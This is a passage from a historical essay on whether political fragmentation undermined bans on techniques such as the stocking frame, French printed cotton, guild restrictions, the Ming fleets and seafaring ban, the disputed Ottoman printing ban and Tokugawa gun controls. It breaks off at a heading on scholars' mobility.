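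Rivalry between rulers was strongest over weapons. A prince who banned a mill lost some revenue each year, but a king who gave up the crossbow could quickly lose a castle. The pope could threaten kings with spiritual punishment if they disobeyed him, but he had no army to protect obedient kings from their neighbours. A rule for all of Christendom therefore had little effect without a power that could enforce it.

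### William Lee's stocking frame

In 1589 William Lee, a clergyman from Nottinghamshire, built a machine for knitting stockings. By the traditional account, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because the machine would take work from poor hand-knitters. The speech that writers usually attribute to her comes from histories of the trade written long afterwards.

Even if the account is accurate, she did not ban the machine. A patent would have given Lee a monopoly, but without one he was still free to knit stockings on his frame. He eventually took his frames and workmen to Rouen, where Henry IV of France had offered support. Henry was assassinated in 1610, the support lapsed, and Lee died in France a few years later. His brother then brought most of the frames back to England, where the industry became established in London and the Midlands.

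Moving to France gave Lee a second chance, but it depended on the goodwill of one king, and the technique succeeded in England, which had turned it down. The case therefore only partly fits the story writers often tell, in which exit defeats a ban. French competition does not seem to have changed English policy. By 1696 Parliament valued the frame enough to ban its export, but the ban came too late because French workshops had been using frames for decades.

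### France outlaws printed cotton

Printed cotton offers much better evidence, because French officials spent more than seventy years trying to suppress it and many of their letters survive. Indian craftsmen could give cotton bright patterns that withstood washing. When European women began to wear it in the later seventeenth century, makers of silk, wool and linen demanded protection. *First Impressions* (Crosby, 2015), an archival history of the French ban, reports that nearly every European country banned the cloth for some period. The Dutch Republic was the main exception.

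On 26 October 1686 the French crown banned imports of painted Indian cotton and the printing of copies in France. It complained that silver was leaving the country and that the old textile trades were shrinking. In 1689 it also banned printing on linen and hemp.

The crown began to undermine its own ban within three months. France had founded an East India Company to win a share of a trade that the Dutch and English dominated, and cotton was the Company's main cargo. The crown therefore let the Company unload the prints already on their way and have approved workshops print plain cottons. Officials marked the legal cloth with a parchment tag and a lead seal, which dealers could easily move to other cloth. By the summer of 1689, printers had lost and regained the right to work three times, which helps explain why many kept their printing blocks. Rivalry with other states had weakened the ban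 from the beginning, because France wanted the profits of the Asian trade as well as protection for its weavers.

More than eighty rulings followed before the ban ended, and the penalties grew harsher. From 1726, people who printed or distributed the cloth faced years rowing in the king's galleys, and armed smugglers in bands of three or more faced death. A 1729 declaration ordered that women caught smuggling be whipped, branded and banished for three years. In the Vivarais, a southern district, courts hanged 77 men for smuggling and sent 631 people to the galleys in the fifty years from 1730. These totals include salt and tobacco smugglers and extend two decades past the end of the cotton ban. Crosby argues that the harshest sentences for cotton are hidden in the records among those for other contraband.

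The crown also punished customers. According to *Dare to wear* (Percival, 2023), the ban on wearing the cloth dated from 1705, and police punished nearly 500 Parisians, most of them women, for wearing or owning it between 1727 and 1738. One of them, a stocking maker named Saint-Claire, went out in the summer of 1729 in a gown and skirt patterned with red and black flowers. She lost the clothes and paid a fine of 200 livres, two thirds of which went to the spies who had reported her. In Rennes, officers arrested 54 women in the street on one day in August 1736, including a countess and a marquise.

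### Smugglers, foreign printers and hidden workshops

Foreign cloth got past the ban from the start. In 1688 provincial officials complained that merchants were selling prints from Holland and England as if they were the Company's. Marseille had permission to import cottons from the eastern Mediterranean, and in 1708 the crown's trade advisers admitted that they could not keep prints out of the kingdom while that exemption lasted.

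Printers also set up close to the French market. MAP Academy's *Indiennes* mentions workshops in Avignon, which belonged to the pope, and in Mulhouse, which lay outside the kingdom. French Protestants helped to start the trade in Geneva and other Swiss towns. The cotton ban does not fully explain why these people left France. Louis XIV had outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, a year before he outlawed cotton prints, and many of them would have left even if cotton had remained legal. Crosby notes that silk and wool makers blamed printing for luring away their workers, when the real cause was the flight of Protestants.

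France sometimes managed to extend its ban abroad. In 1734 it paid the papal government to stop cotton printing in Avignon. France could bargain with a small territory surrounded by its own land, but it had no such leverage over England or the Dutch Republic.

However, much of the forbidden cloth came from inside France. In Paris, printers and dealers worked in enclosures such as the Temple, where the old privileges of religious orders and great nobles kept the police from entering freely. In 1708 the crown gave a special commissioner the right to search these places and even the royal residences. These hidden workshops did not depend on foreign governments. They resemble the universities and boroughs that sheltered heterodox thinkers in Mokyr's account, and an empire with similar privileged places would have had the same trouble enforcing a ban.

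In Crosby's judgement, cloth printed illegally in France remained worse throughout the ban than the prints that leaked in from the rest of Europe. Stamping a pattern was easy to learn, but making colours that survived washing took the right chemicals in the right order, and French printers could not experiment openly. After legalisation, French firms had to hire Dutch, German and Swiss workers, some of whom refused to share their masters' latest methods. The chemist Pierre-Joseph Macquer reported in 1763 that more than a hundred printing works had opened since the ban ended and that almost eighty had already failed. The most successful printer, Christophe-Philippe Oberkampf, was born in Germany and relied on relatives abroad for workers and recipes.

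Reason's *Before Drug Prohibition, There Was the War on Calico* says the French ban "never worked". That is fair if the aim was to stop people from wearing prints. But the ban also prohibited textile printing, and it held the French industry back so badly that France needed years to catch up. It did not reduce the supply of prints in Europe.

### Why France relented

Foreign competition could change French policy quickly when few powerful people objected. In the 1720s, new printed woollens from England were entering France alongside smuggled cottons. In 1729 the crown allowed Jacques Le Marcis, a merchant from Normandy, to print wool by a method he had apparently learned in England. The colours did not easily fade or run, and the wool makers stood to gain from the new product.

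Cotton printing had stronger opponents, and the ban had created some of them. By 1727 almost 15,000 people in Rouen made *siamoises*, a linen-and-cotton cloth that was a legal substitute for Indian prints. The city's merchants feared that if printing were legalized, printers would buy cheap plain cotton from abroad and ruin this business.

Officials therefore retreated in stages. In 1749 a senior trade official, Michau de Montaran, listed several options, including allowing printing only in the border provinces of Brittany, Flanders and Alsace. In 1752 the crown permitted reserve dyeing, in which wax keeps the dye off part of the cloth, and printers began to use this permission as cover. In a letter published anonymously in 1756, in the name of a Dutch merchant, the writer boasted that he was sending his whole stock of prints into France in bales labelled as reserve-dyed.

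By then people were arguing publicly about the ban. The economist François Véron de Forbonnais argued in 1755 that legalizing cloth printing would stop other countries from enriching themselves at French expense. The Abbé Morellet added in 1758 that it would keep silver in the country and supply cloth for the African slave trade. The established manufacturers replied that it would ruin them, and those in Lyon claimed that 200,000 households would lose their livelihood.

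The crown legalised printing in September 1759. France was at war and deep in debt, and the new finance minister, Étienne de Silhouette, had been chosen for his skill at raising money. Forbonnais was his chief adviser, and Crosby believes that without these two men the ban would have continued. Many of their arguments were based on foreign competition, which had been just as visible decades earlier. Those arguments became policy only because the crown was short of money and had changed its minister. The crown still protected French producers, first with a 25% duty on foreign prints and then, in 1785, with a new ban on importing them.

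England's ban was narrower. From 1700 Parliament restricted imports but let English printers work for export, though much of their cloth is thought to have stayed in the country. Around 1721, when Parliament also forbade people to sell or wear printed cotton, crowds attacked women who wore it, stripping several of them and throwing acid on their clothes. The law still allowed printing on other cloth and for export, which was enough for the industry to keep its skills. By Crosby's account, people had been ignoring the remaining restrictions long before Parliament lifted them in 1774. The pressure for repeal came largely from within England, where Richard Arkwright and his partners had learned to spin cotton by machine and wanted to sell the cloth. Banning the use of a product evidently did much less damage to the technique than banning its manufacture.

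### Bans that lasted for generations

Some restrictions survived for generations despite nearby competitors. Parliament outlawed the gig mill, a cloth-finishing machine, in 1551. The machine turned up in the seventeenth century under the name "mozing mill", but Parliament didn't repeal the law until 1809, after what Mokyr calls feverish lobbying by both sides. In France, journeymen papermakers used sabotage and arson to hold back the Hollander, a Dutch machine for pulping rags, for much of the eighteenth century.

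Printing presses are an even harder case for the fragmentation argument. In the 1460s guilds of scribes resisted the press and soon failed. The printers then formed their own guilds and, in Mokyr's account, froze the technology until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the printers of Basel, the same city that had prospered by adopting the ribbon loom, stopped Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts. Guilds in many towns had the same interest and could reach the same decision without an emperor or pope to coordinate them, which left an inventor few places to go.

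The guilds' entry rules made moving even harder. *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (Ogilvie 2020) draws on 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies. In a sample of 1,102 guilds, the average fee for becoming a master equalled 276 days of a labourer's wages. Most guilds also required town citizenship, and many turned people away because of their religion or parentage. A craftsman who fled one guild town with a new machine was therefore likely to face another guild's entry rules in the next town.

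Ogilvie's history also shows that competition between states did not weaken guilds everywhere. After 1500, guilds slowly lost power in England and the Dutch Republic, but in central, Nordic and Iberian Europe they grew stronger by allying with absolutist rulers and moving into new export industries. All these countries belonged to the same states system, so something else must explain why their guilds fared differently. Local competition sometimes loosened guild rules. Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente, in a column for VoxEU, describe how the textile trade in Lille relaxed its training rules in the late seventeenth century, when non-guild weavers in the Flemish countryside were undercutting it.

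Governments abolished guilds in many places, though the last European guilds survived until 1883. France abolished its own in 1791 and, under Napoleon, extended the policy to parts of Germany, Italy, Switzerland and the Low Countries. Military rivalry played a part, since French armies brought abolition to these places. But this history counts against the claim that large empires protect old techniques and political division undermines them, because in several countries an empire that ruled much of the continent abolished guilds that had survived centuries of competition between small states.

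The survival of guilds matters to this argument only if they blocked new techniques, and historians disagree about how often they did. *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (Epstein 1998) argues that guilds helped develop and spread technology. Apprenticeship passed skills from one generation to the next, travelling craftsmen carried ideas between towns, and guild secrecy could let inventors profit from their work for a time. On this view, guild masters had reason to welcome improvements that saved materials or made their skill more valuable, and they resisted mainly those that made skilled workers unnecessary.

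In his reply to an earlier draft of Epstein's article, Mokyr accepted that guilds spread technical knowledge and saw no contradiction between that and their conservatism. He was more sceptical that guild secrecy had protected inventors. Even if it once had, he argued, most guilds eventually came under the control of people who threatened innovators. By then, guilds often fixed prices, which stopped inventors from underselling their competitors, and dictated exactly how members had to make each product.

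Much of the disagreement is about timing and which inventions count. A guild could train excellent clockmakers for two centuries and still oppose the first machine that replaced them. Mokyr bases his reply on the general opinion of historians and a few striking cases, and neither he nor Epstein counts how many inventions guilds accepted for each one they blocked. Some of Mokyr's own examples are defeats for the guilds. In the 1560s, for instance, the French king overruled the armourers of Paris when they tried to stop three coppersmiths from making a better helmet.

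### Were these governments simply bad at enforcing laws?

Weak enforcement could explain many of the failures even without rival states. Early modern governments had few police and badly paid officials, so even a single government ruling all of Europe might have failed to suppress printed cotton.

The French salt tax supports this explanation. Salt was a royal monopoly, and the tax on it could be a hundred times higher on one side of a river than on the other, although both banks were French. Smugglers had exploited these differences for generations before they added cotton to their loads. Soldiers at the crossings, sometimes unpaid for long periods, took bribes. The crown punished salt smugglers with floggings and the galleys but never stopped the trade. Customs clerks had even less reason to look for cotton. Forbonnais reported that they considered the search unnecessary work because private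 tax collectors paid their wages and the search mattered only to the king and the state.

But these governments could enforce some bans. The English authorities kept the gig mill largely out of use for two centuries, probably because the machine was too large to hide easily and cloth workers had good reason to report one. Cotton dresses were easier to hide, and customers wanted to keep them. The Paris police still made a serious effort. Percival counts 50 offences in 1729 and 181 in 1736, though the rise could reflect either more lawbreaking or closer policing. She links the campaign to the ambition of one police chief, René Hérault, and considers it unmatched at other times or elsewhere in France.

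French cloth printers fell behind during the ban, while printers in Switzerland, England and the Dutch Republic improved. If French officials had merely failed to enforce the ban, French printers could have carried on and kept pace. The ban was therefore strong enough to damage production in France, and the technique advanced because other governments allowed it. Weak enforcement is a good explanation of why Parisians could wear printed dresses in 1750, but it does not explain why the best European ones were likely to be foreign.

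The reasons for repeal suggest that both poor enforcement and competition between states undermined the ban. Morellet wrote that the ban had done no good because the authorities had always enforced it badly. He and Forbonnais also argued that France was losing trade to its neighbours, which would not have worried a ruler of all Europe. The two causes reinforced each other, since foreign workshops gave smugglers more goods to carry and made the border harder to police. A stronger test would compare France with large empires that also had long frontiers and corrupt officials, to see whether their bans lasted longer.

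This evidence comes from a record that favours bans that failed famously. The French crown issued more than eighty rulings on printed cotton because people kept disobeying, and each ruling left documents. A successful ban might leave a single law and no court cases. Repeated laws are not always evidence of disobedience, however, because governments sometimes reissued old rules as a matter of routine. Later readers' tastes probably added to the imbalance. Smiles's *Leaders of Industry* traced Britain's industrial greatness to the energy of its common people, and readers of such books would have preferred an inventor who outlasted a foolish ruler to one who gave up.

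There is no full list of the techniques that European guilds, towns and rulers prohibited, so nobody knows what share of the bans failed. In 1561 the city council of Nuremberg made a coppersmith promise not to sell his improved lathe to anyone outside his craft, and then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. Historians know about the lathe because the council had to act twice. If the coppersmith had put it away after the first warning, there might be no record of it.

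## Bans in China, the Ottoman Empire and Japan

If competition between states defeated European bans, then bans should have lasted longer and been evaded less where one government ruled. Supporters of that view usually cite three examples, all of which specialists have revised. In the traditional accounts, Ming China stopped sending out the world's largest fleets, the Ottoman sultans kept the printing press from their Muslim subjects for more than two centuries, and Japan gave up guns. Much of the specialists' disagreement is about whether the governments banned anything.

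A technique can disappear from a country, or never arrive, without a ban. The government may stop paying for it, as the United States did with Moon landings after 1972. Its users may lose interest, as soldiers do with weapons in a long peace, or too few people may ever have wanted it. Under a ban, the authorities try to stop people who want to use the technique. This tends to produce smuggling and punishments while the ban lasts, and a rush of new users when it ends. The French ban on printed cotton had all of these effects.

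### Who stopped the Ming fleets

Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions from China to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The historian Joseph Needham described them as peaceful and almost scientific voyages, on which some 26,000 troops had mainly ceremonial duties. Another historian, Robert Finlay, considers this picture "seriously skewed", according to the Wilson Quarterly's *The Ming Voyages*. After the seventh voyage, the Ming court sent out no more fleets of this kind.

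The American geographer Jared Diamond made the end of China's ocean voyages the best-known example of a unified empire suppressing a technology. In his account, a faction hostile to the navy won power at court, and a new emperor decided that the ships wasted money. His order to stop the voyages and dismantle the shipyards applied to all of China, so the country lost its tradition of building ocean-going ships. Columbus, by contrast, was turned down in several countries before the king and queen of Spain gave him three small ships. Diamond concludes that Europe, with its 2,000 principalities, never had "one idiot in command of all Europe who could abolish a whole technology". He says Chinese emperors also put an end to clocks and water-powered machinery, but doesn't say which emperors gave the orders or when.

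The surviving records show a longer struggle involving more people. Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, explains the end of the voyages as part of a fight over money between the emperors and their officials. The Yongle emperor, who launched the voyages, paid for them out of the tax treasuries. He put palace eunuchs in charge of the treasuries and the fleets, and kept the proceeds for his own projects, which included a new capital and several wars. His officials had to raise the money but received hardly any of the proceeds.

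In 1421 lightning burned down three halls of the new palace. The emperor took the fire as a possible warning from Heaven and asked for criticism, and officials used the opportunity to attack the voyages. He suspended them, but later imprisoned his critics and ordered another voyage in 1424. He died that year, and his son, who owed his throne to the officials, stopped the voyages again. His grandson resumed them in 1430, just after the minister who had most firmly opposed them died.

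In 1435 the throne passed to an eight-year-old boy, and the officials took control. They abolished the sea-going fleet's command, broke up its ships or converted them into boats unfit for the deep sea, and moved its crews to river transport. In 1436 they turned 15% of the tax grain into a fixed silver allowance for the emperor, which made it harder for him to draw on public money. When he grew up he seems to have wanted to revive the voyages, but the Mongols captured him in 1449 and the court turned its attention to the northern border.

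The government had stopped the voyages three times in fourteen years and restarted them twice. China's single ruler could issue an order that covered the whole country, but that did not make the order final. The third stop lasted because officials gained control of the money, dispersed the navy and then faced a more urgent threat on land. Diamond's claim about shipbuilding also goes too far. The court had new seagoing ships built for foreign envoys in 1439, and in 1446 the emperor planned to punish an official for delivering one late. Chinese shipwrights may have forgotten how to build Zheng He's largest ships, but they could still build ships that crossed the sea.

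This was a withdrawal of state funding. Part of Diamond's argument still holds, because nobody else in China could have paid for such fleets, whereas an explorer in Europe could take his proposal to another king. But that part explains why an expensive project may end when the only government that could fund it loses interest, and it would apply even if no government had ever banned anything.

Diamond traces Europe's division and China's unity to their coastlines, mountains and rivers. McNeill (2001) objects in *The World According to Jared Diamond* that permanent geography cannot explain a temporary lead, whether China's earlier one or Europe's later one. He also doubts that China's land would favour unity so clearly without the man-made Grand Canal. He gives examples to show that division did not always bring power. India was divided for most of its history and repeatedly conquered, and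 the many small states of West Africa's forest zone gained no advantage over their northern neighbours. Europe itself was divided in the eighth century but not powerful.

These objections are strong against the claim that political division by itself produces growth. They do not apply to the narrower claim about bans, because India's many rulers might have been unable to act together to suppress a technique even if they did little to encourage new ones. Diamond responds to the Indian case by arguing that an intermediate degree of division is ideal, but without an independent way to measure that degree, he can fit the idea to almost any history.

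### The ban on private seafaring

The Ming dynasty banned private traders from seafaring more than thirty years before Zheng He first sailed. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019) quotes the founding emperor's proclamation of 1371 that "not a single plank is allowed out to sea". Foreign trade was to pass through official missions from states that paid tribute to China. Private traders could be executed, and their families and neighbours exiled. Later rules targeted the ships themselves. By the usual account, building a ship with more than two masts became a capital offence in 1500, and in 1525 the Jiajing emperor closed the whole coast.

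The Yongle emperor enforced the ban strictly while he was sending out the state fleets. In Siu's view, he was strict partly to keep the profits of overseas trade for himself. After the voyages ended, the court had less reason to keep private ships in port, and coastal officials wanted their local economies to recover. In 1437 the court allowed people on one stretch of coast to fish at sea, which gave smugglers cover. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian after 1452 and in Zhejiang after 1472.

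Many officials charged with enforcing the ban helped break it. Local officials or military officers took part in most of the smuggling cases that Siu found in the court's records from 1368 to 1529. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean traveller shipwrecked on the Chinese coast, wrote that merchants regularly sailed abroad and sold foreign goods in public. Some historians see this trade as a reaction to strict enforcement, while Siu argues that private traders were filling the gap left by the state fleets. If he is right, private sailing boomed after the decision that supposedly stopped ships all over China.

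The court could still tighten the rules when it felt threatened. In 1449 the rebel leader Huang Xiaoyang besieged the port of Guangzhou with more than 300 ships, and the court issued new sailing bans that year and again in 1459 and 1460. But *Human Trafficking within and from Ming China* concludes that the early Ming controls failed in the longer term and even encouraged a trade in people.

Enforcement was harshest between 1550 and 1567, and it increased the piracy the court wanted to reduce. Pirate attacks rose from about one a year to about thirty, according to a summary by the Independent Institute, an American think tank. In the underlying research, *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, Kung and Ma (2014) compared coastal prefectures and found that the rise in attacks was 1.3 times greater in those better suited to making silk, where merchants had the most trade to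 lose.

Pirates may have preferred silk districts because there was more to steal, but many of them had been merchants and returned to trade once it became legal. Some also operated beyond the court's reach, including Wang Zhi, the most famous of them, who ran his business from islands in Japan. Exit and leakage therefore worked against a unified empire too, because the emperor did not rule the places where his subjects could sail and sell their silk.

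In 1567 the court allowed licensed merchants to trade abroad from a port in Fujian, though it still forbade them to sail to Japan. Historians often describe this as a surrender to coastal interests. Lim argues in *From Haijin to Kaihai* that the court arrived at the policy gradually as it looked for a way to end the piracy. On either account, the pressure came from smugglers, coastal communities and the cost of fighting pirates. No neighbouring state had grown so strong through trade that China had to copy it.

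The ban had lasted 196 years on paper, much longer than the French ban on printed cotton but not as long as the English law against the gig mill. It otherwise closely resembled the French ban. Both governments threatened smugglers with death, relied on officials who profited from the trade, and wanted a share of it themselves. The Ming case therefore suggests that poor enforcement and strong demand can undermine a ban even under a single government. The lack of a serious commercial rival may still help explain why the court waited so long to change course.

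### Ottoman decrees that nobody has found

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Germany around 1450. According to the standard story, the Ottoman sultan Bayezid II responded in 1485 by forbidding printing in Turkish, which his subjects then wrote in Arabic letters. His son Selim I is said to have renewed the order in 1515, with death as the penalty. On this account, the ban lasted until the 1720s and kept the Muslim world from sharing in the intellectual gains that printing brought to Europe.

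Nobody has produced the text of either decree. According to *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010), a writer in a Turkish historical journal mentioned the ban in 1911. Five years later, another contributor objected that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so the first writer could not have seen such a decree. Most later historians still repeated the claim that there was a ban.

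*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), by the American historian Kathryn Schwartz, traces the story of an Ottoman printing ban to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers took up in the nineteenth century and historians turned into an established fact in the twentieth. Schwartz writes that the available sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). In her view, Europeans assumed that any capable society would print, and they used the supposed ban to explain why the Ottomans did not.

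Some early reports describe Ottoman reluctance to print but mention no law. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes the sixteenth-century Habsburg ambassador Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq, who wrote that the Ottomans believed their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. Pearse also mentions the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one early reference to a ban concerned only non-Muslims who wanted to print in the language of their Muslim rulers.

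Printing was certainly legal for some of the sultan's subjects. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal set up a press in Istanbul in 1493 and printed the Torah and other books in Hebrew letters. Armenians had a press there by the 1560s. In 1588 the sultan allowed two Italian merchants to import books, and some imported books were in Arabic. Christians in Aleppo began printing in Arabic letters in 1706, two decades before the ban on doing so supposedly ended.

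Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decrees are doubtful but still believe that printing in Turkish was severely restricted. They point out that no Muslim press is known from before the 1720s, although people in the empire had the necessary skills. They also cite the edict that allowed the court official İbrahim Müteferrika to open a press in Istanbul. According to the edict, printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden", which sounds like the end of a prohibition.

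However, the edict may have a simpler explanation. It gave Müteferrika an exclusive right to print in Turkish, which a printer might want even if no law stood in his way, just as William Lee wanted a patent for his stocking frame. The edict also reads like an advertisement. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, notes that the edict lists as many as ten benefits of printing and predicts that books will become numerous.

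Printing spread slowly in the Ottoman Empire. Müteferrika published 17 books before he fell ill in 1743, and his successors added only 16 more by the end of the century. Ayalon treats his press as an accident in a society that was not ready for it. In France, by contrast, cloth printers rushed into the cotton trade as soon as it was legal.

The licence's restrictions do not account for most of the missing output. It excluded religious books, which probably had the largest market, and a committee of scholars had to check the rest. But the authorities allowed books on Islamic subjects from 1802, and only 60 of the 278 books that new presses published in the decade after 1831 were religious. By then the state was creating demand through an official newspaper, schoolbooks and government publications. Cairo followed a similar course. According to Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums*, government printing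 began there in the 1820s and commercial presses followed in the 1850s, in a city with a long-established trade in manuscripts.

Even without a ban, few Ottoman subjects could have used a printed book. Historians usually put literacy at 2% to 3% around 1800, compared with 10% to 30% in sixteenth-century Western Europe, though the Ottoman figure is uncertain. Literacy was low partly because there were few books. Mokyr calls this kind of problem "frequency dependence", in which a technique cannot succeed until enough people have adopted it. This can keep a technique out of use for centuries even if nobody forbids it.

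### Why a sultan might withhold approval

Coşgel and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the sultan's revenue. Ottoman rulers depended on religious judges, teachers and preachers to persuade people that the sultan had a right to tax them. These men owed much of their influence to their control of learning, which passed from teacher to student by word of mouth. Cheap books would have let people learn without them. The sultan might therefore have ruled a richer country but collected a smaller share of its wealth.

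In their model, the ruler's revenue is:

R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

- θ is how productively people may use the press. It is 1 if the ruler blocks the press and rises to a maximum, θ*, if he leaves people free to use it.
- S₀ is the wealth available for taxation without the press, and β₀ is the base rate at which the ruler can tax it.
- γ is the effect of the press on people's willingness to pay. It is negative if printing weakens the ruler's supporters.

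Suppose free use of the press would double the country's taxable wealth, so θ* is 2. The table shows the ruler's revenue for three values of γ, where 100 is his revenue with no press.

| Effect on willingness to pay (γ) | No press | Limited use (θ = 1.25) | Free use (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (−0.3) | 100 | 116 | 148 |
| Medium (−0.8) | 100 | 102 | 90 |
| Large (−1.2) | 100 | 93 | 60 |

A ruler who would lose little support by allowing the press allows it, because his smaller share of a much larger total is still worth more. One who would lose a moderate amount permits some uses and censors others, which is roughly what European kings did. One who would lose enough support earns the most by blocking the press completely, even though his country would be twice as rich with it. Coşgel and colleagues place the Ottoman sultans in this last group.

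Political fragmentation plays only a small part in this account. The model also includes the cost of enforcement, and Coşgel and colleagues think bans were harder to enforce in Europe because printers could move to another state. But they put more weight on what rulers stood to lose. By 1450 European kings depended less on the Church for their authority than sultans did on their own religious establishment, and universities had already broken the Church's hold on book production. If this is right, an emperor of all Europe might also have welcomed the press, as long as he did not need priests to help collect taxes.

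The same reasoning explains why the Ottomans quickly adopted guns, which increased both their conquests and their power over taxpayers. The janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, began using firearms within a few decades of the 1380s, and most carried guns by the middle of the sixteenth century. Rivalry with powerful enemies in Europe and Asia gave the empire an urgent reason to adopt better weapons, but it put much less pressure on the sultan to adopt the printing press, because an army could win battles without printed books.

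Coşgel and colleagues attribute the timing of the approval to a decline in the standing of the religious leadership. A few families had come to dominate its highest office, and five of them produced 12 of the 42 men who held it in the seventeenth century. Sultans increasingly relied on provincial notables instead, so they had less to lose by allowing printing.

The theory gives a plausible reason for a ban, but it does not show that there was one. It would explain equally well why a sultan never encouraged Muslims to print, even if nobody had asked him for permission. Coşgel and colleagues respond to the objection that demand was low by arguing that printing would still have made the empire somewhat richer. But a printer has to pay for a press and type before he sells any books, and a small gain to society over several generations would not have covered his costs. Proof that the authorities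 shut down a Muslim printer's press before Müteferrika's time would be clearer evidence of a ban.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543, when its regional lords had been at war with one another for decades. Japanese smiths soon copied the weapon and improved it, for instance by adding a cover that let soldiers fire it in the rain. By 1600 the country had some of the best guns in the world. Then the wars ended, and the Tokugawa family ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 until 1867.

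The best-known account of what followed is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. He argued that the Japanese turned away from firearms after 1637 and returned to the sword for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin hoped the example would encourage people who wanted to control nuclear weapons. Mokyr has cited the case as a successful prohibition, and Diamond describes how the government licensed fewer and fewer workshops until they could make only three guns a year. In an early review, *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) praised Perrin's telling of the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's claim that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilized life.

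Japanese historians reject much of the story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) uses their archival work to show that guns remained common in the countryside. Villagers in parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, shortly after the date when Perrin thought the Japanese had turned against them. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, mostly for hunting and for protecting crops from animals.

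Writers who follow Perrin often begin the story in 1588, when the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. Officials enforced the order unevenly and cared mainly about who could carry swords in public, because swords distinguished warriors from everyone else. Even a major revolt did not lead to lasting disarmament. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, in which peasants used guns against government troops, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

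Japanese authorities controlled how people used guns. In an ordinance of 1610, they threatened to wipe out any village whose people took up bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Domains kept registers of firearms, and villages decided who could be trusted with one. One village took a gun from a man it considered selfish and gave it to someone else. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that they would not shoot at each other, so protesters who brought guns usually fired them only as signals.

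The development of guns as weapons of war declined in Japan, and historians disagree about why. The newsletter writer lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, finds it quite natural that people would lose interest in guns once their civil war was over. He also quotes Alexander Astroth, who disagrees that peace simply made firearms irrelevant and argues that the shogunate "deliberately put an end to" their manufacture and improvement.

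Both explanations may be partly true. A government that feared its own lords had good reason to limit gun-making, and it could do so more easily when those lords had no wars to fight. Enomoto's figures do not settle the matter, because they show how many guns villagers had, not whether lords wanted better ones. Evidence that the shogunate stopped lords who tried to buy or develop better weapons would support Astroth, while evidence that lords hardly tried would make peace the better explanation.

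Isolation made the restrictions easier to keep. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and limited European trade almost entirely to the Dutch at Nagasaki, so a gunsmith had almost no way to leave and work for a foreign king. Some knowledge still came in through the Dutch, but no hostile neighbour was likely to invade with better guns. Diamond thinks the policy "could work only in isolated Japan", and he expects a European prince who gave up guns would soon have lost his lands or changed his mind.

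In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within months the shogunate lifted its early seventeenth-century ban on building large ships. The shogunate and several domains then bought modern Western weapons, which they used against each other in the civil war of 1868. Rivalry changed Japanese policy far more quickly than it had changed French policy on cotton, because the danger was military and plainly visible to the shogun's officials.

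### Unity, isolation or low demand

The three countries provide four cases, because the Ming court treated its own fleets and private ships quite differently:

| Case | How long | How complete | Main motive | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming state fleets | From 1435, for good | Complete | Officials' control of public money | Nothing; later attempts failed |
| Ming private seafaring | 1371–1567 | Poor, with periods of strict enforcement | Coastal security; court monopoly | Piracy and coastal pressure |
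| Ottoman printing in Turkish | Until the 1720s | Almost complete, but a ban is unproven | Disputed | Court approval, then state demand |
| Tokugawa guns | About 1600 to the 1850s | Common in villages; little military progress | Public order; control of lords | Threat from abroad |

Suppression was most complete where the government stopped paying for something or where few people seem to have wanted it. The clearest ban, on private seafaring, was also the one people broke most openly. None of these cases shows an empire keeping its subjects from a technique that many of them wanted, over a long period and without widespread evasion. Less famous techniques may provide better examples, but the argument has usually relied on these.

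Isolation explains the survival of Japan's gun restrictions better than political unity does. Japan, China and Korea had no common ruler, so the restrictions were a local ban. They survived because Japan's neighbours posed little threat and few people could leave. The Ottoman Empire was far less isolated, with Venetian merchants and several printing communities in its capital, so low demand or religious reluctance is a more likely reason for the lack of printed Turkish books.

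Japan took up guns eagerly while its lords were at war and stopped improving them after one family had defeated the rest. This change came too quickly to be explained by geography or an old attachment to the sword. Unification had this effect mostly by ending the wars, rather than by helping the shogunate enforce bans. Peace removed most of the demand for better weapons, so the shogunate had much less to suppress.

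This effect would be strongest for weapons, because a ruler's need for them depends on what his rivals have. It would be much weaker for printed cotton or foreign silver, which people want whether or not their country is at war. In Japan, peace gave the lords little reason to want better guns, but guns were still useful for protecting crops from wild boar. On Shiiba mountain, the number of guns rose by about a third between 1745 and 1836.

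## Statistics on scholars, censorship and invention

Historians remember the ribbon loom, printed cotton and the Ming fleets because their stories are striking. Large datasets depend less on such memorable cases. Since 2005, economists have compiled lists of thousands of scholars, banned authors and inventions, including many people who never faced a trial or fled across a border. The European lists cover scholars and their books far better than machines, so they test the part of the argument that was already strongest.

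### How often scholars moved

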